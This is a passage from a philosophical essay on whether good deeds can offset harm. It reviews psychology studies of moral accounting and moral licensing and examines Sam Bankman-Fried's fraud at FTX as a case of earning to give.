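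The main objection to the view that there is no balance is that some overall judgments seem plainly true, such as that Madoff was a worse man than Buffett. But we can often compare two people without a total, if one of them does worse in every respect that matters. Madoff took more from the people he harmed, lied more, gave far less, and gave money that wasn't his. We could also say that an overall judgment is true whenever every reasonable rule for combining acts gives the same answer. Madoff would then be a bad man, since he failed all six rules, but there would be no verdict on Martin, because the rules give different answers about him.

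Without a total, we can't make hard comparisons, such as whether the lender who gave away $90 million is better or worse than a neighbor who never harmed anyone and never donated. Some theories of desert also need a total. In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan graphs how well off people deserve to be given how virtuous they are, which requires one figure for each person's virtue. If there is no such figure, we can still say that the lender deserves blame for the loans and praise for the gift, but not how happy he deserves to be.

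People can still set priorities among their duties without a ledger of their past acts. Foerster imagines waking up to find that he is failing in seventeen duties and doesn't have the willpower to meet them all. He thinks he should start with those that do the most moral good for the effort they take, and calls this "moral triaging," after the way doctors choose which patients to treat first in a disaster. Someone who triages is choosing among things she could still do, so she doesn't need to know how her life adds up so far. She also doesn't assume that meeting some duties excuses her from the others.

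The loss is greater for someone who has done wrong and wants to know when he has done enough. Yuan knew he needed 3,000 good deeds, and after more than ten years he could say he had done them. If good and bad acts can't be added up, the lender has no such target. He can finish repaying his borrowers, because he owes them a definite amount, but no gift after that will stop the loans from counting against him. He would need some other reason to go on giving.

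## How people judge someone who harms and then gives

Several of the arguments about the moral ledger relied on what most people would say, such as that saving 300 lives doesn't entitle a surgeon to kill her brother-in-law. Psychologists have tested some of these guesses by asking people, but mostly about litter and air travel rather than predatory loans.

Johnson and Ahn (2021), in *Principles of moral accounting*, ran nine studies in which people read short stories about someone who does both harm and good. In one story, Riley uses about five pounds of throwaway plastic in a week. Cleaning up that much plastic costs $9, so Riley gives $9 to an ocean cleanup project. Other stories involved littering, flying, racial discrimination and fraud. Readers rated how much blame or praise the person deserved overall, from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised).

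### Four findings

Each of the first four studies changed one thing about the stories. About 100 people took part in each of the first three and 150 in the fourth, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Readers were kinder to | than to | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm followed by an equal good | The same harm alone | 1.07 |
| Harm followed by twice as much good | Harm followed by an equal good | 0.25 |
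| Harm, then good | Good, then harm | 0.60 |
| Someone who litters and cleans up the same place | Someone who litters and cleans up another city | 0.19 |
| Someone who litters and cleans up another city | Someone who litters and mows a neighbor's lawn | 0.11 (could be chance) |

Here d is the average difference between two versions divided by how much that difference varies from reader to reader. The last three values follow from the confidence intervals in the paper. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.07 means about 86% of readers judged the person who made up for the harm more kindly. A d of 0.25 means about 60% judged the person who did twice as much good more kindly, compared with 50% by chance.

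Doing an equal amount of good therefore removed much of the blame, but the average score stayed below zero. Someone who judged only by net effect would have scored Riley at zero, while someone who thought Riley had broken a moral rule, and that good results can't excuse that, would have given the $9 no weight.

When Riley gave $18 instead, enough to clean up twice as much plastic as Riley used, readers still leaned slightly toward blame, though this could be due to chance. If readers simply added up the good and the harm, the second $9 should improve their view of Riley as much as the first. Giving harm extra weight doesn't explain the mismatch, because each dollar of good would still count the same.

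The finding about order seems to support the view that a lender who reforms at 60 is better than a generous man who takes up lending at 60, but the study doesn't show how people react to order alone, because the stories differed in other ways too. When the donation came first, readers learned that Riley used the plastic *because* last week's donation covered it. That makes Riley more like the man who hits a waiter and thinks he has already made up for it than the surgeon who saved her patients sincerely and came to hate her brother-in-law years later.

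Johnson and Ahn suggest that people tally different kinds of harm separately, so that a good deed mostly makes up for harm of its own kind. That would mean cleaning up another city makes up for littering better than mowing a lawn does, but the evidence for this was weak. People distinguished more clearly between repairing the harm one had done and doing some other good deed, which better fits the case for restitution. If the same pattern held for the lender, people would think little better of him for funding debt relief instead of a hospital, unless the relief reached his own borrowers.

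### Why people judge this way

Johnson and Ahn think readers are mainly judging the character of the person they read about. Someone capable of a bad act is still capable of it after doing something good, and a person who does a lot of good may not be much more trustworthy than one who does a moderate amount.

A gift could improve a person's reputation without fully restoring it, even if nobody weighs the good he did against the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of rich people are callous, and that half of the callous ones would make ruinous loans but only 2% of the others would. When we learn that a man made such loans, the chance that he is callous rises from 10% to about 74%. Then he gives away most of his fortune, which 2% of callous rich people and 5% of the others would do, and the chance falls to about 53%. If he had given twice as much, and gifts of that size were half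 as common in both groups, the chance would still be about 53%.

In the second, third and fourth studies, readers also rated the person's character, and these ratings rose as blame fell. Doing good equal to the harm raised the character rating sharply, and doubling that good made little further difference. The fifth study compared the ten stories. Making up for the harm reduced blame most in the stories where it most improved readers' impression of the person. It may also have reduced blame more where it undid more harm. How strongly people felt that the act broke a rule didn't matter. However, ten stories is a small sample for these comparisons.

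In the sixth study, 400 people judged a traveler and a company that paid to offset their carbon emissions. Participants' impressions of character predicted blame about seven times as strongly as their sense that emitting carbon broke a rule. Their general agreement with utilitarian or rule-based principles predicted almost nothing. People who say we should do whatever brings the most good apparently judge offsetters much as other people do.

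These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since people who blame someone for flying may then rate that person's character lower. The last three studies address this by changing the impression of character while keeping the acts the same. In one, Taylor flies across the United States and pays for enough trees to absorb the carbon. Some readers first learned that Taylor volunteers at a homeless shelter, and others that Taylor cheats on a partner and lies to relatives. Those who read about the cheating and lying blamed Taylor more, though the flight and the trees were the same.

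This is good evidence that impressions of character affect blame, but the comparison between theories is less fair than it looks. A simple utilitarian view makes exact predictions that can turn out wrong, while a character-based view predicts little until researchers have measured how people infer character, as Johnson and Ahn acknowledge. A utilitarian could also reply that having $10 stolen hurts more than a gift of $10 pleases. That might explain why people don't fully forgive a thief who gives, but not their reaction to the flight, since nobody feels robbed by one passenger's emissions.

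### Sums, averages and the worst act

Decades earlier, Birnbaum's *Morality Judgments* (1972) had shown that people don't simply add up bad acts. He asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles to rate pairs of acts, such as keeping a dime found in a phone booth and poisoning a neighbor's dog for barking. Rated alone, keeping the dime scored 8.79 and poisoning the dog scored 1.95, on a scale from 1 ("extremely evil") to 9 ("not particularly bad or wrong").

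When one act in a pair was very bad, the other act had less effect on the students' rating, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern. If they had been adding or averaging, replacing one act with a worse one would have changed the rating by the same amount whatever the other act was. The students also rated pairs with a wide gap between the two acts as worse than the average of the two. Still, an averaging formula predicted the ratings quite well overall, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95.

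Birnbaum's pairs contained no good acts, but two years later Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good and bad deeds. According to the summary in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), they found that the worst deed dominates the judgment of a person and that good deeds compensate only partly. The 2026 paper tests language models, which mostly do add up a person's acts.

In *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, Landy and Perry (2024) found that participants seemed to average everything relevant they knew about a person, without giving extra weight to the bad parts. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, they give the example of Sam, a brutally honest colleague who tells you that your haircut looks terrible. Sam scores high on honesty but low on compassion. Participants cared most about whether a person was honest, helpful, compassionate,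 loyal and responsible, and they didn't think anyone could have too much of these traits.

This seems to contradict Birnbaum, but Landy and Perry told people about traits, whereas Birnbaum described acts. Someone who reads that a man poisoned a dog has to infer what he is like, which is easy because few decent people poison dogs. A donation to charity shows much less about a man's character, since plenty of unpleasant people donate. Bad acts could therefore carry extra weight when people infer traits from acts, even if they then average good and bad traits with equal weight.

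People may not use a single rule for these judgments. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, tested several formulas against the judgments of participants who learned about a person one piece of information at a time. Judgments of virtue and of vice followed different formulas, some of them weighted averages and others closer to the probability calculation about the callous lender.

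They also cite Siegel and colleagues (2018), who found that people change their minds more readily about someone they think is bad than about someone they think is good. In Johnson and Ahn's third study, however, a good impression fell further after a bad act than a bad impression rose after a good one. This may be because the good impression came from a single small deed, such as a $9 donation. A donor with forty years of good works might keep his reputation longer.

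### Good deeds by people with a bad record

Johnson and Ahn asked people to judge the harm and the good together, but Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, asked only how good the good act was. In their first study, a man impulsively runs into a burning building to save a child's kitten. Some readers knew nothing else about him, and others learned that he had raped and assaulted seven women. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the rescue 6.2 on average when they knew nothing else about him and 5.4 when they knew about his crimes. A larger repeat found a smaller gap, 5.2 against 4.7.

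Suspicion about motives doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a second study, 84% of those who read about the rapist believed he had no ulterior motive for saving the kitten, and the gap remained when the researchers excluded everyone who suspected one.

In another study, about 1,500 people judged a man whose record and good deed varied. The worse his record, the less credit he got for giving a homeless man a penny, holding a door for an elderly woman or chasing a purse snatcher. Talking in the theater did not lower his credit, but making a rude gesture behind people's backs lowered the credit he got for giving the penny.

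Most readers therefore lean slightly toward Aristotle over Hurka on whether a mean person's one kind gift can be fully generous. By Markovits's standard this is a mistake, because the rapist and the stranger saved the kitten for the same reason.

The discount did not appear for one deed: pulling a child out of the path of a car earned about the same credit whoever did it. This may be only weak support for the lender, whose gift also saved children, because average ratings for the rescue were all above 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for differences to show, and the man in the story risked his life. In a review of research, *Deconstructing moral character judgments*, Hartman, Blakey and Gray (2021) report that acts far beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are "somewhat redeeming," which fits Foerster's intuition about kidneys.

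Protzko and Schooler also tested whether a good record excuses a bad act. In their scenario, a man shoves a child to the ground hard enough to break the child's arm. Readers blamed him just as much if he volunteered at a homeless shelter as if he was a serial rapist. This result conflicts with the study in which readers were kinder to the version of Taylor who volunteers.

The results probably differ for two reasons. People can disagree about whether flying is wrong at all, so a good record can tip their judgment, but hardly anyone would excuse breaking a child's arm. The study of the shove also divided 206 people among six groups, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Johnson and Ahn found (d ≈ 0.3). It is therefore weak evidence that a reputation for charity never protects a wrongdoer.

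### Profiting from the good deed

In the studies described above, doing good earned at least some credit. But Newman and Cain (2014) found in *Tainted Altruism* that people sometimes thought worse of someone who acted from both selfish and charitable motives than of someone who acted only for gain. Suppose one firm makes $1 million selling perfume, and another makes $1 million organizing charity walks that raise $10 million for hospitals. The finding suggests that many people would think worse of the second firm, despite the money it raised for hospitals.

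Newman and Cain attribute this to what people compare the act with. When somebody profits from charity, people notice that the person could have done the same good without taking the profit, but when somebody simply makes money, most people don't consider that the person could have been doing good. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) confirmed the effect in a preregistered replication. It is the only one listed on the *Tainted Altruism* page of FORRT's online record of replications.

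Riley, by contrast, gained nothing from the $9 donation. This suggests that people judge profit made through a good deed more harshly than profit made before it. Ray, who gave $90 million to have his name on a hospital, may therefore lose more respect for the naming than for his thirty years of loans, even though the loans seem worse. Critics of Buffett's tax savings may be reacting in a similar way, since someone who keeps his shares and gives nothing doesn't draw that complaint.

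Observers also discount public good deeds because they suspect the person of seeking a reputation, according to earlier research described by Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) in *People Are More Skeptical of Others' Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*. As the title indicates, people are less suspicious of their own public good deeds. This gap appears when they judge themselves and others separately, but not when they compare the two directly. A donor who announces a gift may therefore not see why anyone doubts his motives.

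### When a bad person seems to have changed

Klein and O'Brien (2017) found, according to Protzko and Schooler, that people are more inspired by someone who has quit drugs or gambling than by someone who never used drugs or gambled. But drugs and gambling often hurt the addict most, so this may not mean that people can come to see the lender, who ruined others, as a different man.

Johnson and Ahn's last study comes closer to Ray's case, because the person does harm, such as fraud, and then makes up for it. In some versions the person felt guilty or ashamed first, and in others the person knew the act was wrong but didn't feel bad about it. Readers thought better of the remorseful person, blamed that person slightly less, and thought a repeat less likely, but they still gave that person more blame than praise. Guilt and shame had the same effect, although the guilty person didn't want to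 be bad, while the ashamed person was concerned with looking bad. This is some evidence against the view that motive decides how people judge, since shame of this kind is close to Ray's motive.

Remorse can also make people judge someone more harshly. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* reports seven experiments on how observers judge people who behave worse in public than in private. Observers can see such a person's private good deeds as hypocritical if they think he is using them to feel less guilty about his public wrongs than he should. So people may judge the lender more favorably if guilt leads him to close the business, and less favorably if giving makes it easier for him to keep lending.

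Timing and honesty also affect these judgments. Johnson and Ahn describe research by Newman and colleagues (2010) in which people gave far more weight to what someone did near the end of life than to earlier conduct. That would favor the man who gives everything away from his hospital bed. They also describe a study by Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) in which people trusted someone again after an untrustworthy act only once they had seen a consistent run of trustworthy ones. Some never regained trust if the person had also deceived them, as Madoff deceived his clients.

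### From litter to fortunes

Johnson and Ahn's participants lived in the United States and leaned liberal. Most of the harms they judged were small, and the stories included fraud but not murder or other extreme wrongs. The largest good act was only twice the size of the harm. The man who robbed 200 families would save ten children for each family, and nobody has shown that the effect of giving more keeps shrinking at that scale. It may instead jump when the good is spectacular, as the rescue of the child suggests.

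The studies also changed one feature at a time, so their results don't predict how people will react to a real donor, who may have apologized, repaid some victims, waited until a newspaper called and put his name on a building. Johnson and Ahn leave open whether planning in advance to make up for a harm, which is the difference between Sophie and the lender, makes others think better or worse of a person's character.

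Readers of these stories also had nothing to gain from the people they judged, unlike a museum or university that receives a donor's money. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) reports that people rated wrongdoers as more moral when they themselves benefited from the wrongdoing (an average of 3.36 versus 2.97, d = 0.25). Telling people that they would have to account for their judgment did not change this bias. Trustees who judge a donor's character more favorably than newspapers do may well be sincere.

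The 2025 and 2026 papers test related questions and don't repeat Johnson and Ahn's nine studies, so the evidence for the four findings still comes mainly from the original samples.

### Whether this supports a ledger

These experiments weaken one argument for the plain sum, that everyone already thinks this way. They give some support to blameworthiness offsetting, since most readers blamed people less after they had made up for a harm. They don't support wrongness offsetting, because the scale measured blame, not whether the harm was permissible.

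In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya found in four experiments with 1,438 people that many judge some acts to be wrong but permissible, such as refusing to change seats on a plane so that newlyweds can sit together. Judgments about rights predicted what people thought permissible, and judgments about character predicted what they thought wrong. So a reader who blames the lender less after his gift may still think he had no right to treat his borrowers as he did.

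A survey also can't show that the majority is right. If most people gave only partial credit for good that equaled the harm, a consequentialist could answer that most people don't count strangers' lives properly. She could add that respondents are deciding whom to trust, which matters in choosing a business partner but doesn't settle what a dead philanthropist deserved. The results fit better with judging people by character, but they don't prove that view, since people could be wrong to care so much about character.

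Philosophers can't dismiss these results entirely, however, because they also rely on reactions to invented cases, as Thomson does with Transplant. It is better to ask which reactions survive careful thought. Protzko and Schooler found that the tendency to give less credit to someone with a bad record was weaker among people who enjoy thinking hard, and absent in roughly the quarter who enjoy it most. That is some reason to think that the tendency is partly a gut reaction, and that the lender's gift deserves a little more credit than most people would give it at first.

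## What planning to give does to the earner's conduct

Unlike the people in those experiments, who were judging somebody else, Sophie has to judge herself in advance, when she already wants the job. If planning to give makes people like her careless about harm, the argument from net effect could mislead many of the people who rely on it, even if it is sound.

An earner who plans to give might feel that the future gift entitles her to behave a little worse now. Or she might see the harm she is doing and decide too easily that the gift outweighs it. Psychologists have mostly studied the feeling of entitlement.

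### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing or planning something good. In 2001 the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some students a chance to reject openly sexist statements, then asked whether a particular job would suit a man better than a woman. Men who had just rejected the statements were more willing to say that it would.

Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin found something similar with money in 2009. They asked people to write a short story about themselves using a list of flattering, unflattering or neutral words, and then to pledge up to $10 to charity. Those who used the flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for the neutral words and $5.30 for the unflattering ones. The researchers think people try to keep a steady sense of their own goodness, so they make less effort to be good when they already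 feel moral and try to make up for it when they feel they have fallen short.

There are two main explanations of how a good deed could license a bad one. A person may treat the good deed as credit that offsets something she knows is bad. Or she may treat it as a credential that makes her next act look innocent, like a manager who hired a woman last month and so feels sure that his reasons for rejecting one today are fair. A lender who treats his giving as credit knows that he is hurting his borrowers, while one who treats it as a credential thinks that a man as generous as he is could hardly be running a cruel business.

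In most licensing experiments the good deed comes first, but four studies by Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant are closer to Sophie's position. Some participants expected to do something good later, such as joining a fundraiser or giving blood, and they then showed more racial bias in their decisions or attitudes than a control group. They did so even when the prejudice was overt and unmistakable, so Cascio and Plant concluded that they were drawing on moral credit. Lewis (2014) reprints the abstract in *The dark side*, a digest of new research.

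Moral credit for a future deed is more worrying than credit for a past one, because the deed may never happen. Someone who gives blood on Monday and is rude on Tuesday has still given blood, whereas Sophie could start excusing bad conduct at 22 because she plans to donate, and then never donate.

People are also quick to believe that they will change. In seven studies by Scott Leith and colleagues, also in Lewis's digest, people shifted their beliefs about whether character is fixed, depending on what suited them. After doing badly at something, they leaned toward thinking that character can change. The lender may tell himself at 40 that he will be generous at 60 partly because the belief is convenient.

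### How much of the effect survives

Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to repeat Sachdeva's findings for a journal issue on preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data. All three of their attempts failed. One had 940 participants, while Sachdeva's donation experiment had fewer than 50.

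The following year, Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 licensing studies with about 7,400 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. At that size, about 59% of the time, a person who had just been reminded of their goodness would behave worse than one who hadn't. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments that failed to find the effect often went unpublished.

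In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed this research, using two methods to correct for unpublished studies that found no effect. The estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations with one method, which would lower the 59% to about 55%, and roughly zero with the other.

A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues may explain some of the mixed results. They found more licensing when participants were observed than when they weren't. A good deed may therefore lead to bad behavior less by making people feel virtuous than by protecting their reputation. The Conversation distinguishes moral licensing, which happens in the donor's mind, from "reputation laundering," in which charities make a bad donor look good by taking his money. Rotella's result suggests that the two are harder to separate in practice.

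The licensing effect therefore seems small at best, and researchers have mostly measured it with minor acts minutes after the good deed. The ethicist writing in The Conversation puts too much weight on it in advising charities to vet donors for their risk of moral licensing. The ethicist also advises donors to treat giving as a duty and not as a way to earn the right to do something bad, which is good advice even if the effect turns out to be zero.

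None of these experiments asked anyone to estimate how much harm a job would do. A better reason to doubt Sophie's estimate, and one that doesn't depend on licensing, is the warning from 80,000 Hours that people tend to overrate the option that would make them rich.

### People who think in outcomes and people who think in rules

The results could also be mixed because people differ. Gert Cornelissen and colleagues tested this in three studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in PsyPost's *Do-gooder or ne'er-do-well?* (2013). Some participants judged right and wrong mainly by outcomes, and others mainly by rules. The researchers asked them to recall something ethical they had recently done, then had them either divide coins with a partner or take a test that they scored themselves.

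After recalling a good deed, outcome-minded people gave their partners fewer coins and were more likely to cheat on the test. Rule-minded people gave more and cheated less. Outcome-minded people seem to have been balancing their deeds, and rule-minded people seem to have been trying to stay consistent.

If this finding is right, it seems bad for earning to give, because the idea appeals most to people who think in outcomes, and they are also the ones most likely to treat a donation as permission to behave badly. But consistency is risky too. Cornelissen's group warns that when a rule-minded person breaks a rule, "violating a rule becomes the norm." A rule-minded lender who has misled ten borrowers may go on misleading others without feeling any need to make up for it, whereas an outcome-minded one might at least start giving.

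The three studies used small stakes and date from the same period as the licensing experiments that later failed to replicate, so they support a reasonable guess about who is at risk but don't establish it. Someone who takes the guess seriously could still choose a charity by its outcomes and follow fixed rules about how to earn the money, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours now recommends.

### Laundering money in one's own head

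Guilt might work in the other direction, making people who earn money unethically more generous with it. In a video from Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, the behavioral economist Alex Imas describes experiments he and his coauthors ran to test how long this generosity lasts.

The research started from mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into categories and spending each one differently. For example, people spend a lottery win more freely than the same amount of salary. In the first experiment, participants either lied or told the truth for $20 in cash, and then had the chance to donate some of it. Those who lied were far more likely to donate.

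Some participants first had to put their $20 through what Imas calls a laundering lottery. It carried a tiny chance of winning more and a tiny chance of losing the money, but nearly everyone got $20 back. The lottery didn't change how they had earned the money, yet the liars now treated their money as the truth-tellers treated theirs, and their extra generosity disappeared.

In a second experiment, participants earned $15 by lying and another $5 by doing something ethical. Some received the two sums separately, and others received all $20 in one envelope. Those who received the single envelope behaved as if they had earned all of it honestly. According to Imas, pooling the money let them regard any particular dollar as one they had earned ethically.

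He applies this to investors, who may own shares in both a gun maker and a grocery chain and feel little guilt about the guns. The same would be true of most large fortunes. The lender's profits have passed through company accounts, dividends and thirty years of reinvestment, so he has had many more chances to forget their source than somebody holding a $20 bill. A man like Buffett would have little need to forget his mobile-home loans, because they bring in only a small part of Berkshire's profits.

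So guilt is an unreliable motive for giving. If it came from concern for whoever was deceived, a meaningless lottery shouldn't have removed it, because the lie was the same afterward. People seem to feel guilty about the money instead. That also makes guilt a poor guide to whom to pay, since someone who wants to get rid of tainted money can give it to anyone. The shopper who kept the $40 and later gave $40 to charity may have been trying to get rid of it.

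Guilty donors may still deserve some credit. Some think about the people they harmed, and would presumably still want to repay them after any number of lotteries. The experiments also suggest that a lender who doubts his resolve could keep the profits from his worst loans in a separate account, so that he can't mistake them for other money.

Sophie doesn't rely on guilt, because she decides to donate before she earns anything. The most famous person to follow her plan was Sam Bankman-Fried.

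### Sam Bankman-Fried's plan

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill, around 2012. He cared about animal welfare and was thinking of working for a charity, but MacAskill suggested earning to give instead. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street and reportedly gave about half his pay to charity. He left in 2017, founded a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research, and in 2019 started FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies.

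FTX grew very quickly. *Forbes* estimated Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $26 billion at its peak, and he said he would give nearly all of it away. He became the most prominent example of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast in the spring of 2022.

FTX was supposed to hold its customers' deposits, but Alameda used them. Many customers who sent dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda, unlike other customers, withdraw far more than it had deposited. The money went to real estate, political contributions and investments, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026).

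In November 2022 customers became worried about Alameda's finances and rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which didn't have it and filed for bankruptcy within days. Customers, investors and lenders were short by more than $11 billion, according to Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, and about $8 billion of that belonged to customers.

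A New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

### What became of the gifts

He gave mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022 and focused on risks to humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million, or about 2% of the customer money later found missing. He had also made smaller gifts, including some to animal and global health charities.

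The fund's staff, and MacAskill, who advised it, resigned as FTX collapsed. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. Some groups had hired people or begun projects expecting money that never came.

Groups that had already received money faced claims from the bankrupt company. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed to return $550,000. The recipients had done nothing dishonest, but the money had probably belonged to somebody else, as with Picower's estate.

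### What customers got back

FTX's customers did much better than Madoff's. Many have received more than 100% of their claims, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US Appeals Court Upholds Conviction of Disgraced FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried*. Selling FTX investments that had become very valuable, especially a stake in the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, helped to pay customers back.

The percentage is misleading, though, because the bankruptcy court valued each claim at prices from November 2022, when cryptocurrencies had crashed. Someone with one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of about $17,000. The bankruptcy plan promised customers with smaller claims 119% of their value, which would have come to about $20,000. When the first payments went out in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. The customer had also gone more than two years without access to the money.

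Bankman-Fried has used the recoveries to argue that FTX was always solvent and only ran short of cash. His appeal failed on June 12, 2026. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the judges relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*. Under that decision, anyone who uses an important lie to get someone to hand over money commits fraud, even if he did not want the victim to end up poorer. The appeal judges wrote that any later rise in the value of what Bankman-Fried bought "is irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud."

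In this respect, whether conduct is illegal doesn't depend on its net effect. A customer who got back every dollar had still lost the choice of whether to lend the money to Alameda.

### His legal position

By December 2026 Bankman-Fried had few options left. Kaplan had rejected his request for a new trial in April, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he wants the justices to decide whether juries in cases like his should hear about victims' losses, and whether the $11 billion forfeiture is constitutional. White had already said his chances there were slim.

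He also applied in June for a type of presidential pardon that takes effect after a prisoner has finished his sentence and restores rights such as voting. The White House had said in February that President Trump would not pardon him, according to Fortune.

### The case that the idea encouraged the fraud

Without earning to give, he might have gone to work for an animal charity, where he would have had no customers to defraud. This is a weak objection to earning to give, since many other people followed the same advice into finance and defrauded nobody.

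A more serious charge is that the reasoning behind the plan encourages reckless bets. A second million dollars makes much less difference to a person's own life than the first, so most people won't stake everything they have on a nearly even bet. But for someone who plans to give it all away, the second million may save almost as many lives as the first. Bankman-Fried concluded that such people should take far bigger risks.

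In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Suppose a donor repeatedly bets his whole fortune at the same odds. Each round raises the average outcome by 2%, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher than at the start. But the chance that he still has any money is $0.51^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The average rises only because, in that unlikely case, he has 1,024 times his original fortune.

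Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he didn't think utilitarians could justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal," and that he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximize utility. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a motive to make him look bad, but her account fits what he had said in public about risk.

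If it is accurate, he didn't need a feeling of moral license. He could multiply the possible harm to his customers by what he took to be a small probability and find that the good he planned to do with the money was larger. The man who robbed 200 families to buy mosquito nets would reason the same way.

The movement around Bankman-Fried may also have made him easier to trust. A young billionaire who slept on a beanbag and talked about saving lives didn't look like a swindler. Charity work helped Madoff in a similar way, except that Bankman-Fried may have believed much of what he said.

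### The case that he broke its rules

Advocates of earning to give had written against this kind of conduct well before FTX existed. MacAskill excluded "reprehensible" careers in his 2013 paper, and 80,000 Hours had advised against seriously harmful jobs since 2017. Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead one of the movement's largest funders, published an essay warning that trying to maximize any one thing is dangerous. He wrote that effective altruists do well only when they temper maximizing with ordinary decency.

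When FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that if it had misused customers' money, he was outraged. He said that people in the movement should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and pointed to passages where he and others had already said so. He admitted that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and had a lot to reflect on.

Some evidence suggests that giving wasn't the motive for Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX. Much of the money went on property, politics and investments. A few days after FTX collapsed, the *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a message whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that it had, though that wasn't all of it. He later said he hadn't meant the messages to be public.

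In 2024 MacAskill argued that Bankman-Fried's fraud probably didn't come from a calculation. He drew on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that they rarely weighed costs and benefits before breaking the law, and that most hardly thought about their victims. On this account, Bankman-Fried was careless and overconfident and didn't look closely at what his company was doing with other people's deposits. Plenty of founders with no interest in charity have done the same.

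Still, the rules don't completely clear the idea of blame, because many of the reasons advocates gave for them were about consequences. Someone as confident as Bankman-Fried can accept all of those reasons and think he is the exception. A person is much more likely to keep a rule against stealing if he thinks the money simply isn't his to use. MacAskill did recommend giving some weight to rights, but people could easily take up earning to give and ignore that advice.

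### What one case can show

The Bankman-Fried case shows that advocates of earning to give couldn't tell from the outside whether their most successful donor was honest. His fraud also did the damage 80,000 Hours had warned about, costing many charities money and tying the whole practice to a crime. Advocates who had said that fraud would backfire can fairly say they were right, but Bankman-Fried had heard that argument and committed fraud anyway.

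A single famous fraud case can't show that planning to give makes people more likely to commit fraud. That would require comparing the rate of fraud among people who earn to give with the rate among similar people in similar jobs who don't. Suppose 1,000 people earn to give in finance and technology and one turns out to be a major fraudster. That would be alarming if the usual rate for similar people in those jobs were one in 100,000, but unremarkable if it were one in 1,000. Nobody knows either rate, and a famous case may make fraud among people who earn to give seem more common than it is.

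Even a low rate might matter, however, because the losses are so large. If each of those 1,000 people gives $50,000 a year, together they give $50 million, and they would need 160 years to match the $8 billion that FTX's customers were missing. But 80,000 Hours estimates that a dollar spent on mosquito nets does about 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American, so if the donors gave to mosquito nets, two years of giving would make up for the loss. A consequentialist who takes comfort in this is doing the same kind of calculation that Ellison described, and the customers would still have a complaint against the man who used their money.
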